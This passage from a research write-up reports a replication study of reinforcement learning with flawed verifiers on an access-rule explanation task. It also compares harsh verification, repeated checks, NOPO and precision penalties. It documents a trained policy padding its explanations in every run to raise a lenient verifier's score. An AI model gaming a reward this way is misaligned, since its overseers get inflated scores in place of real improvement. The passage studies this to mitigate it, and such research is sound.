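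Across all settings, the sufficiency verifier did some damage in each of the ten replication runs, and in seven the damage was more than two standard errors above zero. The policy also padded its explanations in every run. The optimistic slope was again steeper, at 0.565 compared with 0.175 for the pessimistic slope. The ratio of the two was 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5), compared with 2.3 (interval 1.7 to 7.3) in the original experiment.

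The size of the damage didn't replicate. The original slope predicted 0.311 for the first sufficiency run in the replication, but the actual damage was 0.084. The team tested whether the number of trained parameters, the precision of the weights or the amount of training explained the gap, and none did. A related prediction did hold for Phi-3.5-mini, a different small model, where damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087 when a longer initial fine-tuning gave the policy a better start. A policy may need some competence before it can exploit the verifier.

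The team measured the selection errors used in the formula after the original experiment had finished, so only the replication tests whether they predict results. The replication supports ranking the sufficiency verifier above the stale-policy and coarse ones, but not the predicted amounts.

Several results still rest on one seed, including the original recall-only, outcome-only and judge runs. An attempt to train on real access rules taught little because the task was too easy. Even with the exact reward, 85 of 150 steps had no signal. No flawed verifier did damage that the team could distinguish from zero.

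The "true" reward, F1, is exact, but padding can still score well when there are few features to choose from. In a test of the original policies on real rules they hadn't trained on, the policy that had learned to pad had the highest F1, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error. It cited nearly every feature, giving a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. If a request has three features and two of them matter, citing all three scores 0.80, while citing only one of the two that matter scores 0.67.

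### Should a verifier err on the harsh side?

The advice to lean pessimistic must mean more than lowering every score. Subtracting 0.2 from every score of the sufficiency verifier would change its signed gap from +0.185 to −0.015. The verifier would then count as pessimistic, and the formula would predict less than half the damage. But the explanations would keep the same ranking and advantages, so training would not change. The sign of the average error therefore can't be what causes the harm.

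The hacked runs differ from the others in that padding raised the verifier's score without improving the explanation. The study's design doesn't separate this kind of error from optimism, because its optimistic verifiers make systematic errors, while the only pessimistic verifier that badly disrupts the ranking does so through noise. The study includes no pessimistic verifier with a large systematic ranking error, such as one that never gives credit for citing the user's role, even when the role matters. A policy could learn to leave the role out, which would also be a lasting distortion.

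The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues partly fill this gap. Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, while systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapse. When errors are random, the evidence that one kind is worse is weaker. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false negatives did more damage than false positives. Plesner and colleagues, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), tried many combinations of false positive and false negative rates and found that neither kind of error was generally more important to avoid.

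Harshness makes more sense when a developer can repeat the check. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) rejects a proof if any of several checks finds an error, and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight verification passes accept it. Suppose the lenient verifier from the first table of error rates, which accepts 95% of correct work and 45% of wrong work, made eight independent checks. Requiring all eight to accept would let through 66% of correct proofs and 0.2% of wrong ones, raising J from 0.50 to 0.66. The harsh verifier from the same table, which accepts 55% of correct work, would let through less than 1% of correct proofs. The rule therefore suits verifiers that seldom reject correct work. Repeated checks help less if they often make the same mistakes.

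Another option is to keep a lenient verifier but not directly reward the answers it accepts. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, consider verifiers such as a short set of program tests. A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but in their measurements between a fifth and two-thirds of the programs that passed were also wrong. Their method, NOPO, makes rejected answers less likely and uses accepted ones only to set the strength of the update. It makes no update if the verifier rejects every answer in the group.

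Xu and colleagues tested NOPO on five benchmarks of code, logic and mathematics, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct. A 4-billion-parameter policy solved 52.9% of problems on average when trained with NOPO and 48.9% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter policy solved 52.1% with NOPO and 48.3% with GRPO, although GRPO did slightly better on the mathematics benchmark. This scoring may favour a method that doesn't concentrate on a few accepted answers, so the results don't show how much accuracy on a single attempt improved.

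NOPO is also a reason not to make verifiers harsher in general. It works because a rejection is almost certainly right. If the verifier rejected more correct answers, its rejections would be less reliable.

The team's most specific recommendation for the access-rule task is to add a precision term to rewards based on sufficiency or recall. The term penalises the behaviour the policy exploits without lowering every score. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the weight of such a term matters even when a program calculates every part of the reward exactly. In their version of the task, the policy doesn't see the rules and has to find a minimal reason by testing altered requests and asking whether sets of features are sufficient.

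The first reward included precision but gave more weight to sufficiency and recall. When the minimal reason has three features, the exact answer scores 1.00, an answer with one extra feature scores about 0.76, and an answer missing one feature scores about 0.47, before a small penalty for tests. A policy that is unsure about a feature therefore gets a higher average reward by including it, unless the feature is probably irrelevant. Within 25 training steps, the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%, while the average reward rose slightly.

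The team then reserved half the reward for exactly minimal answers and added a penalty for each extra feature. On new requests, 56% of answers were exact after training, compared with 53% before, a difference well within chance. A second run with the same reward but a different starting policy ended at 6%. The new reward no longer favoured padding, but neither run made the policy more reliable at finding minimal reasons.
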